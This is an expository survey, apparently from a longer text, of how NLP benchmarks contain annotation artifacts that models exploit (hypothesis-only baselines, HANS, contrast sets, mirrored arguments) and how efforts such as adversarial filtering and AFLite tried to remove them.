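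Even the full article is a partial input for this task, because it usually doesn't contain the evidence needed to check its own claims. A score near 100 percent should therefore have looked suspicious. Verma also tested the models on the 1,267 test items of LIAR, a collection of political statements rated by fact-checkers. The models rated a random false statement as more likely to be false than a random true one only 54 to 57 percent of the time, and all of them were less accurate than calling every statement true. LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles about 415, so the change of format may explain some of the drop.

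In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) suspects that article length is a shortcut in Ax-to-Grind, a corpus of Urdu news where fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, reached an F1 of 0.929 on held-out articles from this corpus. But on a second Urdu corpus, where both classes average 160 to 170 words, it labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake, though only half were. A model trained on the second corpus and tested on the first did much better, with an F1 of 0.771.

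This pattern fits a model that treats long articles as fake, but the evidence that length is the cause is incomplete. Haroon did not train a model on word count alone, which would have measured how well length predicts the label. Cutting all articles to 50 words lowered the F1 by only 0.007. This suggests that the model could also use the content, but the cut leaves part of the length cue in place because the average real article is well under 50 words long.

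Some of Haroon's figures are also unreliable. The paper reports a macro F1, the average of the F1 values for the two classes, of 0.005 for the failed transfer, but labeling everything fake in a balanced corpus yields about 0.33. The reported value would fit the F1 for real articles alone. The paper also describes a similar test on sarcasm as a collapse in one place and as prevented by a technical error in another. Neither problem affects the counts of predicted labels in the Urdu test, which clearly show that the model failed on the new corpus.

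Both audits are single-author preprints. Verma's main result is easier to trust because anyone can confirm it by listing the subjects of the two classes.

### Whether full-input models use the cues

A hypothesis-only score, such as 67 percent on SNLI, describes the dataset and the classifier that produced the score. It doesn't show whether another system relies on the same shortcut, and it would be the same even if that system understood every sentence perfectly.

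Gururangan and colleagues tested three strong models trained on complete items. They divided the test items into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had mislabelled. The best model, DIIN, got 93.4 percent of the easy SNLI items right and 72.7 percent of the hard ones. On MultiNLI, its scores were 87.6 and 64.1 percent. Tsuchiya divided the items the same way, using the Naive Bayes model, and found a similar gap in two recurrent neural networks, one of which scored 90.1 percent on easy items and 65.6 percent on hard ones.

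Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on annotation artifacts. The gap makes some reliance likely but doesn't measure the extent of it. The hard items are the ones the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so a model that merely copied the classifier would score zero on them. DIIN got nearly three quarters of them right, so it must have used other information, most plausibly the premise. The hard items may also be harder for other reasons. For example, ambiguous or mislabelled pairs are more likely to be among them.

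Tsuchiya's second experiment is more direct. After training the two networks on complete items, he replaced every word of the test premises with a symbol for an unknown word. If a network decides by comparing the sentences, its accuracy should then fall to about a third. The table gives the results in percent.

| Network | Complete items | Premise blanked out | Blanked out, easy items | Blanked out, hard items |
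|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel (reads the sentences separately) | 76.8 | 54.1 | 66.0 | 33.7 |
| Sequential (reads one after the other) | 81.4 | 48.6 | 56.7 | 34.7 |

Both networks had therefore learned to predict labels from the hypothesis, even though they always had the premise during training. Both lost more than 20 points without the premise, so they were using it too. The more accurate network lost more, which may mean that it depended less on the cues. However, a blank premise is so unusual an input that the network could behave differently on it than on normal items.

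Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) studied a later model, RoBERTa, in *Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*. They edited premises to make 600 test examples and checked whether the model could give a different answer from the one the hypothesis alone suggested. They conclude that a model can learn to use the premise even when its training data are full of artifacts. So it would be wrong to dismiss a model's whole score just because a partial-input baseline also does well.

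### Why a low score does not clear a dataset

A cue can be invisible in each part of an item and obvious when the parts are together. Suppose that a dataset consists of items like these:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A woman is feeding ducks in the park. | A woman is feeding ducks. | Entailed |
| Two boys are playing chess in a café. | Two boys are playing chess. | Entailed |
| A woman is feeding ducks in the park. | Two boys are playing chess. | Not entailed |
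| Two boys are playing chess in a café. | A woman is feeding ducks. | Not entailed |

Every premise and every hypothesis occurs once with each label, so a model that sees only one of them can't exceed 50 percent accuracy. But the rule "entailed if all the words of the hypothesis are in the premise" labels every pair correctly. The rule is a shortcut, because it would also label "The dog fed the child" as entailed by "The child fed the dog".

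Real datasets contain this cue. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis in 8.8 percent of the entailed pairs, but in only 0.2 percent of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, roughly 96 percent of such pairs are entailments. SICK passed the hypothesis-only test, but Lai and Hockenmaier (2014), cited by Gururangan and colleagues, found that word overlap between the two sentences is highly predictive of its labels.

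Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) argue in *Misleading Failures of Partial-Input Baselines* that an item may have a shortcut even if a partial-input model gets it wrong. They built artificial datasets with trivial patterns that no partial-input model can detect. They also gave a hypothesis-only model some simple patterns from the premises of SNLI, and it then solved 15 percent of the items that had counted as hard because a hypothesis-only model got them wrong.

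A baseline can also fail because it is too weak. The nine baselines for the Story Cloze task revealed no shortcut, but a linear classifier with better-chosen features then solved most of the items. DPR is an even clearer case because its hypotheses repeat the premise with the pronoun filled in, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient", so the hypothesis contains everything a person needs to choose the label. Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only model still got only 50 percent, but the best model given both sentences did no better. The low score reflects the models' inability to do the task and doesn't show that the data is free of shortcuts.

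Unbalanced labels can also hide a cue, because a cue improves accuracy only if it changes which label is most likely. In SICK's test set, 56.7 percent of items are neutral and 14.6 percent are contradictions. Among items containing a particular word, the share of contradictions could triple to about 44 percent and neutral could still be the most likely label. The word would then not improve a classifier's accuracy, even though it carries information about the label.

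## Experiments that change the test items

Researchers can also check whether a model uses a cue by changing the test items without retraining the model. They build a challenge set of items on which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. A model that follows the shortcut scores 0 percent on this set, and one that follows the intended rule scores 100 percent.

Adding similar items on which the shortcut gives the right answer helps show why a model fails. A model that follows the shortcut should do very well on these items and very badly on those where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, while a model that just has trouble with unusual sentences should do badly on both.

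In an early experiment of this type, Jia and Liang (2017) added a misleading sentence to the end of each passage in SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) reprints an item that asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The passage gives the answer, John Elway, but the added sentence mentions a Jeff Dean who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Such additions misled many of the best models of the time, but not people. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) tested natural language inference with sentences that require only simple inferences about word meanings.

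### HANS and the word-overlap rule

A hypothesis-only model can't detect the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether models trained on MultiNLI follow this rule or one of two narrower versions of it. For each rule, the table gives an item on which it fails and the numbers of MultiNLI training pairs that support and contradict it.

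| Rule | The premise entails every | Premise and hypothesis | Pairs for | Pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | hypothesis made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | unbroken series of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | complete grammatical unit in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

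The overlap rule is right for 89 percent of the training pairs to which it applies. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis ("I don't care" and "I care"), so a model could learn another shortcut for them. The 261 exceptions make up less than 0.07 percent of the training set. At this rate, a test set of 10,000 pairs would contain about seven exceptions, and a model that got all seven wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

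McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 items in HANS from 30 templates. For each rule, five templates produce items where the rule gives the right answer and five produce items where it gives the wrong one. The nouns and verbs make sense in any combination, so a model can't reject a hypothesis for being absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". Every verb occurs at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training set in each construction that matters for the test.

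The researchers trained four models on MultiNLI: DA, ESIM, SPINN and BERT. DA ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in order, and SPINN receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Model | MultiNLI | Overlap, entailed | Subsequence, entailed | Constituent, entailed | Overlap, not entailed | Subsequence, not entailed | Constituent, not entailed |
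|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT got nearly all the entailed HANS items right and most of the others wrong, so its average of about 55 percent over the six columns is not the result of guessing. Its accuracy also varied by sentence type. It was right on 39 percent of items like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" / "The actor saw the doctor", but on none of those that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" / "The lawyer called the judge".

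HANS is harder for people than MultiNLI. On HANS, crowdworkers got 76 percent right and three linguists got 97 percent. In an earlier study, crowdworkers got 92 percent right on MultiNLI. The crowdworkers who took HANS did about equally well on entailed items (75 percent) and non-entailed ones (77 percent), so the three rules probably don't explain their mistakes.

The scores fit the overlap rule very well but don't quite prove that the models use it. Every HANS hypothesis is made of words from its premise, so a model that answered "entailment" to any short, simple sentence pair would produce the same pattern.

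### Arguments with mirrored twins

Wording can also give away the answer in a task that seems to require reasoning about the world. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a system receives a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. It has to pick the warrant that supports the claim, while the other supports the opposite claim. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 20 times on the 1,210 training items. The best run got 77 percent of the test items right, close to the 79.8 percent scored by people without training in the task.

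They suspected that BERT was using single words, especially "not", and measured how useful such a word could be. A word's coverage ξ is the share of items in which it appears in exactly one of the two warrants. Its productivity π is the share of those items in which the warrant with the word is the right one. A rule that picks this warrant, and guesses when the word doesn't help, has an expected accuracy of

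ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2.

For "not", ξ is 0.64 and π is 0.61 over the whole dataset, so the rule would get 57 percent right. On the test items alone, it would get about 51.5 percent, because π is lower there (0.52). "Not" alone therefore can't explain BERT's 77 percent. Niven and Kao found other useful cues, including "is", "do", "are" and "cannot", and a BERT that saw only the warrants reached 71 percent in its best run.

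They explain the remaining six points by adding the best run's four-point gain when the reason was included with the warrants to its two-point gain when the claim was included instead. This calculation is shaky because the median run did worse with the extra text. It scored 67.5 percent with the warrants alone, 57.4 percent with the reason added, and 50.3 percent with the claim added.

Their other experiment is much stronger. The wrong warrant supports the opposite claim, so they could make a second version of each item by negating the claim and swapping which warrant is right.

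| | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google isn't a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google | Nobody has to use Google |
| Right warrant | Rival search engines don't send their users to Google | Rival search engines all send their users to Google |
| Wrong warrant | Rival search engines all send their users to Google | Rival search engines don't send their users to Google |

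A model that ignores the claim must pick the same warrant for both items in a mirrored pair, so it gets one of the two right and scores 50 percent. This holds for any cue in the warrants or the reason, including cues nobody has thought of. On the mirrored test set, BERT's median score was 50.5 percent and its best was 53.3 percent. The twin sentences of the Winograd test are based on a similar principle.

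Niven and Kao conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The result strongly supports this for BERT trained on the original items. They mention in a footnote that BERT does better than chance if its training data also includes negated claims, and they attribute this improvement to other cues that link claims with warrants.

### Contrast sets

Testing for a particular shortcut requires some idea of what it might be. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes a more general method. The makers of a dataset edit items from its test set by hand, changing as little as possible while (usually) changing the right answer. For example, one item in NLVR2, a dataset of sentences about pairs of photographs, correctly describes two chow dogs standing face to face. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to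 cats, makes the sentence false. A model that relies on a cue in the unchanged wording would still give the old answer.

The edited versions of an item form its contrast set. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model on each. They also measured consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. For four datasets, team members who hadn't written the edits also took the test. The table gives the results for six datasets, in percent.

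| Dataset | Task | Model, original | Model, edited | Consistency | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref | Whom or what does a passage refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES | What follows in a described situation? | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
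| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | – | – |
| DROP | Questions about numbers in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | – | – |

The models lost accuracy on all ten datasets. On IMDb, the model lost 9.6 points while people lost only 0.4, so harder items can hardly explain the model's drop. On Quoref, the model lost 15.1 points and people lost 6.8, so harder items may explain a good part of the drop.

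Consistency scores are hard to compare between datasets because the sets of items differ in size. A model that gets each item right with 80 percent probability, independently of the others, will get both items in a set of two right 64 percent of the time, but all items in a set of five only 33 percent of the time.

Sorting the edits by type can show what a model relies on. In DROP, questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage. The model scored 47.3 percent when the editors changed the order and 67.5 percent when they added a reasoning step.

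The method was also used to test a parser, a program that analyzes the grammar of sentences. The parser had to decide which word a phrase belongs to, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". It gets 95.7 percent of all grammatical links right on a standard test, but its consistency on such pairs was only 17.3 percent. It seems to favor certain combinations of words regardless of the rest of the phrase.

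Each edit took one to three minutes for most datasets, so a researcher could write 1,000 in about a week. Gardner and colleagues recommend writing the edits without consulting a model, since editors who see a model's answers may start to target its particular weaknesses. They also warn that contrast sets can only show failure, because a model that gets every edited item right may still fail on other edits.

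### A hundred copies of BERT

The 2019 HANS results for BERT all come from one fine-tuned model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) later fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. They started from the same pretrained weights each time and varied only the initial weights of the new final layer and the order of the training examples. The table gives the accuracies of the 100 models in percent.

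| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI development set | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| HANS, overlap, not entailed | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| – of these, subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| HANS, subsequence, not entailed | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| HANS, constituent, not entailed | 3 | 24 | 13 |

On MultiNLI, any two of the models gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the pairs on average. Yet some could tell who did what to whom fairly often, while others almost never could. The 2019 figure of 0 percent on swapped subjects and objects was therefore partly bad luck. But the variation was large only for non-entailed overlap items, where even the best model scored just above chance. All the models did poorly on the other non-entailed items.

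Ordinary items also provide some evidence. All 100 models mislabelled the same 526 of the 9,815 MultiNLI pairs. McCoy and colleagues found that in several of these pairs, the hypothesis shares many words with the premise but is not entailed by it. In one, a man leaves his horse behind and borrows another, and the hypothesis swaps the horses' names. These errors make it less likely that the models follow the overlap rule only on HANS's artificial sentences.

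The better and worse models may have learned quite different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues (2022), who grouped the same 100 models by whether they lie in the same basin, a region of low training error. The groups matched the division between models that did relatively well on the overlap items and those that failed.

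Pretraining also contributes to the variation. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the larger BERT five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times on MultiNLI. All 100 models scored between 83.4 and 84.4 percent on test items from the training genres. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar HANS scores. The rank correlation between MultiNLI and HANS accuracy was only 0.07, and accuracy on one challenge set was also a poor predictor of accuracy on another.

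As with the predictors of eye pressure, the ordinary score was of little use for picking the best model. But these 100 scores differ by no more than a point, so MultiNLI scores may still be useful for comparing different kinds of models.

### Missing examples or missing ability

A model can fail a challenge set because it can't learn the intended rule, or because it could fit its training data without that rule. Liu and colleagues try to separate these explanations with a method they call inoculation. They train the failing model further on a small number of challenge items, then retest it on both the original and challenge test sets. If it does well on both, the original training data probably lacked such cases. If neither score changes, the model itself is probably the problem. If the original score falls, the two datasets conflict, for example because one has artifacts that the other lacks.

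They applied this to two pre-BERT models on five natural language inference challenge sets, and to two reading comprehension models on Jia and Liang's items.

| Challenge set | Change | Challenge score after inoculation | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Recovers almost fully | Stays about the same |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Recovers almost fully | Stays about the same |
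| Spelling | A misspelled word | Hardly improves | Stays about the same |
| Length | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Hardly improves | Stays about the same |
| Numbers | New pairs that require arithmetic | Recovers fully | Falls |
| Misleading sentence in SQuAD | A sentence added to the passage | Recovers about 60 percent of the loss | Falls |

100 examples were enough for ESIM to recover over 90 percent of the accuracy it had lost on the word overlap and negation challenge sets. These sets had mostly revealed a gap in MultiNLI that was easy to fill.

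A recovery can be misleading, though, because the model may have learned a new shortcut from the challenge items. ESIM is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that 35 percent of the number items contain "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and 95 percent of these are neutral. Three simple rules of this kind solve over 80 percent of the set. The SQuAD models could likewise learn to ignore the last sentence of every passage. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for RoBERTa on inferences from tables, where training on 100 to 300 challenge items raised the challenge scores but lowered the original ones.

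McCoy and colleagues, who made HANS, ran a larger version of this experiment. They added 30,000 new items from the HANS templates to the MultiNLI training set, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100 percent in every category. To check whether BERT had just memorized the templates, they left some out of the training data. Its accuracy on non-entailed items with one type of relative clause still rose from 18 to 84 percent. But its accuracy on entailed passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors", fell from 100 percent to zero. The training data still contained non-entailed passives, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means "not entailed".

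Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, avoided the HANS templates. They swapped the subject and object of MultiNLI sentences, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labelled the new sentence as not entailed by the original. They reasoned that if BERT already represents subjects and objects but doesn't use them for inference, a few such examples should help with many kinds of sentences, but if BERT lacks this information, it would need many examples of each kind.

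With 1,215 added examples, accuracy on the non-entailed overlap items rose from 28 to 73 percent, while MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 84 percent. Adding 405 examples, about 0.1 percent of the training set, was enough for a perfect score on items with swapped subjects and objects. Accuracy also rose on constructions absent from the added examples, from 33 to 83 percent on items with a relative clause and from 41 to 89 percent on items with a prepositional phrase. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not help.

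BERT had apparently learned a good deal of grammar in pretraining, but fine-tuning on MultiNLI did not teach it to use that knowledge. A low HANS score is therefore good evidence about the fine-tuned model but weak evidence about what the pretrained model could do. Passives were an exception. BERT got only 13 percent of them right after the same training, so it may have lacked the information it needed to handle them. Researchers have also used HANS to test prompt-based training.

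### Citing the failures of older models

Bowman (2021) warns in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers often cite a model's failure long after better models have appeared. Samuel Bowman, who was also the first author of the SNLI paper, accepts that exaggerated claims of success are a problem. But he thinks that understating what models can do is harmful too, because it damages researchers' credibility and leaves people unprepared for the effects of more capable systems.

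Bowman's main example is Jia and Liang's experiment. The best model they tested, ReasoNet, had an F1 of 81 percent on ordinary SQuAD items and 39 percent on items with a misleading sentence. (F1 measures how well the words of the model's answer match those of the right one.) BERT scored 87 and 64 percent a year later, and XLNet scored 89 and 69 percent in 2019. The newer models still lost 20 points or more, but XLNet made about half as many errors on the misleading items as ReasoNet. Bowman knew of no results for the best models of 2021, yet papers continued to cite the original result as if it applied to those models. He points to Linzen's paper, which cites it to support a statement about "current deep learning systems".

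This happens partly because careful analysis takes time. Bowman looked at ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. The same caution applies to the HANS, argument and contrast-set results, which come from BERT, its close relatives and older designs, all trained on the task's own dataset. These results are evidence about how those models learned from such data, but they can't be used to estimate what later models can do.

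Bowman also objects to treating scores on adversarially collected test sets as measures of ability. To make such a set, writers try out items on a particular model and keep the ones it gets wrong. That model scores zero by construction, and similar models will probably do badly too, however capable they are. Even a careful person could score zero on such a set, because people sometimes disagree about the right label, and the writers could keep only the items on which this person disagrees with the majority. HANS, the mirrored arguments and the contrast sets don't have this problem, because their makers chose the items by a rule or by their own judgment, not by whether a model failed on them.

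## Attempts to remove the shortcuts from the data

A random split misleads only if the dataset contains cues that a model can exploit. If the dataset's makers could remove those cues, testing on a random split would be sound again. From 2016 on, researchers tried this on several large datasets. Some added items that cancel a cue, while others removed items that a classifier solved too easily.

### A second photograph for every question

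VQA is a dataset of questions about photographs, and many of its answers are easy to guess from the question alone. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, report that "tennis" is the right answer to 41 percent of the questions that begin with "What sport is". Always answering "yes" to questions that begin with "Do you see a" gives an accuracy of 87 percent. The people who wrote the questions were looking at the photographs, so they rarely asked about things that weren't there.

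This cue lies in the link between a question's wording and its answer, so making "yes" and "no" equally common across the dataset would not have removed it. Goyal and colleagues therefore balanced each question separately. A worker saw the question, its answer and 24 photographs similar to the original, and picked one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. The resulting dataset, VQA 2.0, pairs items as Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments do, so a model that ignores the photographs gets at least one item in each pair wrong.

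On the original data, a model that saw only the questions scored 48.2 percent, and the best model that also saw the photographs scored 60.4 percent. With a balanced training set of the same size and a balanced test set, the scores fell to 41.5 and 56.1 percent. The gap grew from 12.2 to 14.6 points, so the photographs mattered somewhat more.

The balance was incomplete, however. For 22 percent of the questions, workers found no suitable photograph among the 24, for example because they needed a banana that wasn't yellow. For about 9 percent, the most common answer for the new photograph was the same as for the original.

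### Replacing wrong answers that are too easy

Goyal and colleagues knew which cue they wanted to remove. Adversarial filtering, a method that Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced, uses classifiers to find the cues. SWAG has 113,000 items, each with the beginning of a scene and four possible endings. In one, a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage. In the right ending she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and in a wrong one she is in the crowd, watching the dancers. The scenes come from video captions, and the right ending is normally the caption that came next. A language model produced the wrong endings, so the researchers could generate a large supply and choose from it:

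1. The language model generates 1,023 endings for each scene. Nine of them become provisional wrong answers.
2. The researchers split the scenes at random and train a classifier on 80 percent of them to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. They run the classifier on the other 20 percent and look for wrong answers that it scores below the real ending. In each scene, they replace two of these with generated endings that get a higher score.
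4. They make a new random split and repeat the process until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

The classifier combined four models that could use only stylistic features, such as length and word choice. Its accuracy fell from about 60 percent to near chance. Crowdworkers then checked the items and threw out gibberish and any wrong endings that were too plausible.

The filter seemed to work at first, but some cues survived. A simple classifier based on short word sequences got 67 percent on SNLI from the hypothesis alone, while a similar one got only 29 percent on SWAG, where chance is 25 percent. The best model scored 59.2 percent on SWAG, compared with 88 percent for people. But a stronger network that saw only the endings got about 43 percent, and Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that "subtle artifacts still likely remain".

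BERT soon scored over 86 percent on SWAG. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman et al., 2019), a follow-up with the same first author, investigated why. BERT scored 86.7 percent when given the whole item and 74.8 percent when given only the endings. When the words in each ending were also shuffled, it still scored 60.4 percent, slightly more than the best model in the original SWAG paper had scored with the full text.

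They then filtered SWAG's generated endings again, this time with BERT as the classifier. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75 percent, because the filter could only choose among the old language model's endings, which were too different from human writing.

HellaSwag therefore used a better language model (GPT, a predecessor of GPT-3) to write the endings and BERT to filter them. It also added longer passages from the how-to site WikiHow. People got 95.6 percent of the new items right and BERT got 47.3 percent, even though BERT had trained on items from the same distribution.

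This difficulty depended partly on which model was used as the filter. When Zellers and colleagues filtered the WikiHow items with the smaller version of BERT, the larger version got 63 percent right, compared with about 40 percent when the larger version was the filter. Bowman's warning about adversarially collected test sets therefore applies to BERT's low score. But the other models tested did even worse than BERT, so the dataset was also hard for models that weren't used as the filter.

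### Dropping items that are too predictable

Adversarial filtering needs a supply of replacement answers. AFLite, which Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced, removes whole items instead, so it also works on existing datasets. WinoGrande consists of sentences like the one about the trophy and the suitcase, with a blank and two candidates to fill it. Crowdworkers wrote them as twins, two nearly identical sentences with opposite answers, and about 53,000 items passed a check by other workers. The filtering had five steps:

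1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the items, then discard these items. Use the model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the sentence.
2. Train 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a different random selection of 10,000 vectors, and have each one predict the answers to the items outside its selection.
3. Give each item a score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
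4. Remove the 500 items with the highest scores, as long as their scores are at least 0.75.
5. Repeat from step 2 until fewer than 500 items reach 0.75.

In the first round, a typical item is left out of the training data for about 50 classifiers. If 45 of them predict its answer correctly, its score is 0.9 and it may be removed.

The filter left 12,282 items. In one of the items it removed, a monkey enjoys playing with some balls but ignores some blocks because he finds one of the two exciting, and the model has to identify which. A model can get the answer by matching the positive word "exciting" with the balls, which the monkey likes. A search for suspicious words would probably have missed this pattern, because no single word reveals the answer.

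RoBERTa got 79.1 percent of the filtered test items right, compared with 94 percent for people. But it had trained on 40,938 items, including about 31,000 that AFLite had removed, so its training and test items didn't follow the same distribution. Sakaguchi and colleagues mention in a footnote that BERT and RoBERTa performed only at chance level when trained on just the 9,248 filtered training items, which came from a random split of the filtered data. The small number of items doesn't explain this, because RoBERTa reached 74.7 percent when trained on 10,234 unfiltered items.

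AFLite also often removed only one item from a pair of twins, which weakened the protection that twins offer. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining items have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports slightly more than half.

### What the later scores mean

Schwartz and Stanovsky describe what followed as an arms race between datasets and models. The table gives the first and later scores they list, in percent, with the human scores from the original papers.

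| Dataset | Best model at release | Later model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 59 | 86 | 88 |
| HellaSwag | 47 | 93 | 96 |
| WinoGrande | 79 | 90 | 94 |

They list similar rises for three other datasets built with this kind of filtering: ReCoRD (from 47 to 94 percent), DROP (from an F1 of 47 to 88) and αNLI (from 69 to 92 percent). They say that models essentially solve such a dataset within a year or two, and that its successors use more aggressive filtering.

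A model that understands more should also score higher, so the rising scores don't prove that the later models found new cues. The evidence for cues is strongest for SWAG. Between the first models and BERT, the best score on whole items rose by about 27 points, while the best score from the endings alone rose by about 32. Better use of the endings could account for the entire improvement, although this doesn't show how BERT answered when given whole items.

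The case is weaker for WinoGrande. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* notes that a system called UNICORN reached 91.2 percent "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning", but this is a judgment about the field, not a measurement of what UNICORN does. For HellaSwag, one would need to test the later models on the endings alone.

### Too little balance and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that better filters would solve the problem. They start from the condition of Gardner and colleagues that no single word should give information about the label, and show that a dataset can meet it and still have a shortcut:

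| Training text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word occurs once with each label. A model could learn what the words mean, including that "not" reverses the sentiment, or it could memorize the four pairs. A model that memorized them would label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and would have to guess on "good" alone. To prevent this, the dataset's makers would have to balance pairs of words as well, and then longer phrases.

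The XOR function shows where this leads. Its output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Inputs | Correct output | Output of the item added to balance pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The four correct items are already balanced for single inputs, and a model can still learn the function from them. Balancing the pairs too means adding each pair again with the opposite output, and then no rule can be right more than half the time. The same happens in any dataset if its makers balance all word combinations up to the length of its longest text.

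Nobody would deliberately add the incorrect XOR items to a dataset, but a filter can produce a similar result by removing correct items. AFLite's classifiers work on vectors from a fine-tuned RoBERTa, so they may predict an answer because of a cue or because RoBERTa has represented the sentence's meaning well. AFLite gives the item the same score in both cases. Schwartz and Stanovsky expect that filtering with increasingly strong models will eventually leave nothing to learn. They leave open whether some intermediate level of filtering would remove all spurious correlations while still letting models learn the task from the data, and whether an algorithm could find that level.

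Complete balance would also remove the useful defaults that Schwartz and Stanovsky want models to learn, such as the fact that elephants are usually taller than zebras. Another such default is that bananas are usually yellow, which a model would not learn from equal numbers of yellow and other bananas.

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that defaults can mislead, as when many people think that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey because it is the largest city. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, which they do not want models to fall back on. Their argument is about what models should learn from training data, and it doesn't justify a test in which the default is always right. A test of whether a model looks at the picture needs some examples where the default is wrong, such as pictures of green bananas.

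### What filtering does achieve

Even incomplete filtering can make models less dependent on shortcuts. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) used AFLite to reduce SNLI from 550,000 to 182,000 items. They trained RoBERTa on the full set, the filtered set and a random selection of the same size as the filtered set. The table gives the accuracy of the three resulting models on the non-entailed items of HANS, in percent.

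| Training data | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random third | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Filtered third | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

The filtered third was the best training set for all three types, although the constituent scores varied widely between training runs. Results on other tests were mixed. For inferences that need world knowledge, the random third gave better results than the filtered third (56.4 against 53.9 percent).

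Le Bras and colleagues also made a stricter version with 92,000 training items. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6 to 62.6 percent, and a hypothesis-only RoBERTa's fell from 72.0 to 48.5 percent. The filter had clearly weakened the cues in the hypotheses. But the full model's lead over the hypothesis-only model also shrank, from 20.6 to 14.1 points, which suggests that the filter removed many items the full model had solved by using the premise. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1 to 77.8 percent. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove items that are easy for legitimate reasons.

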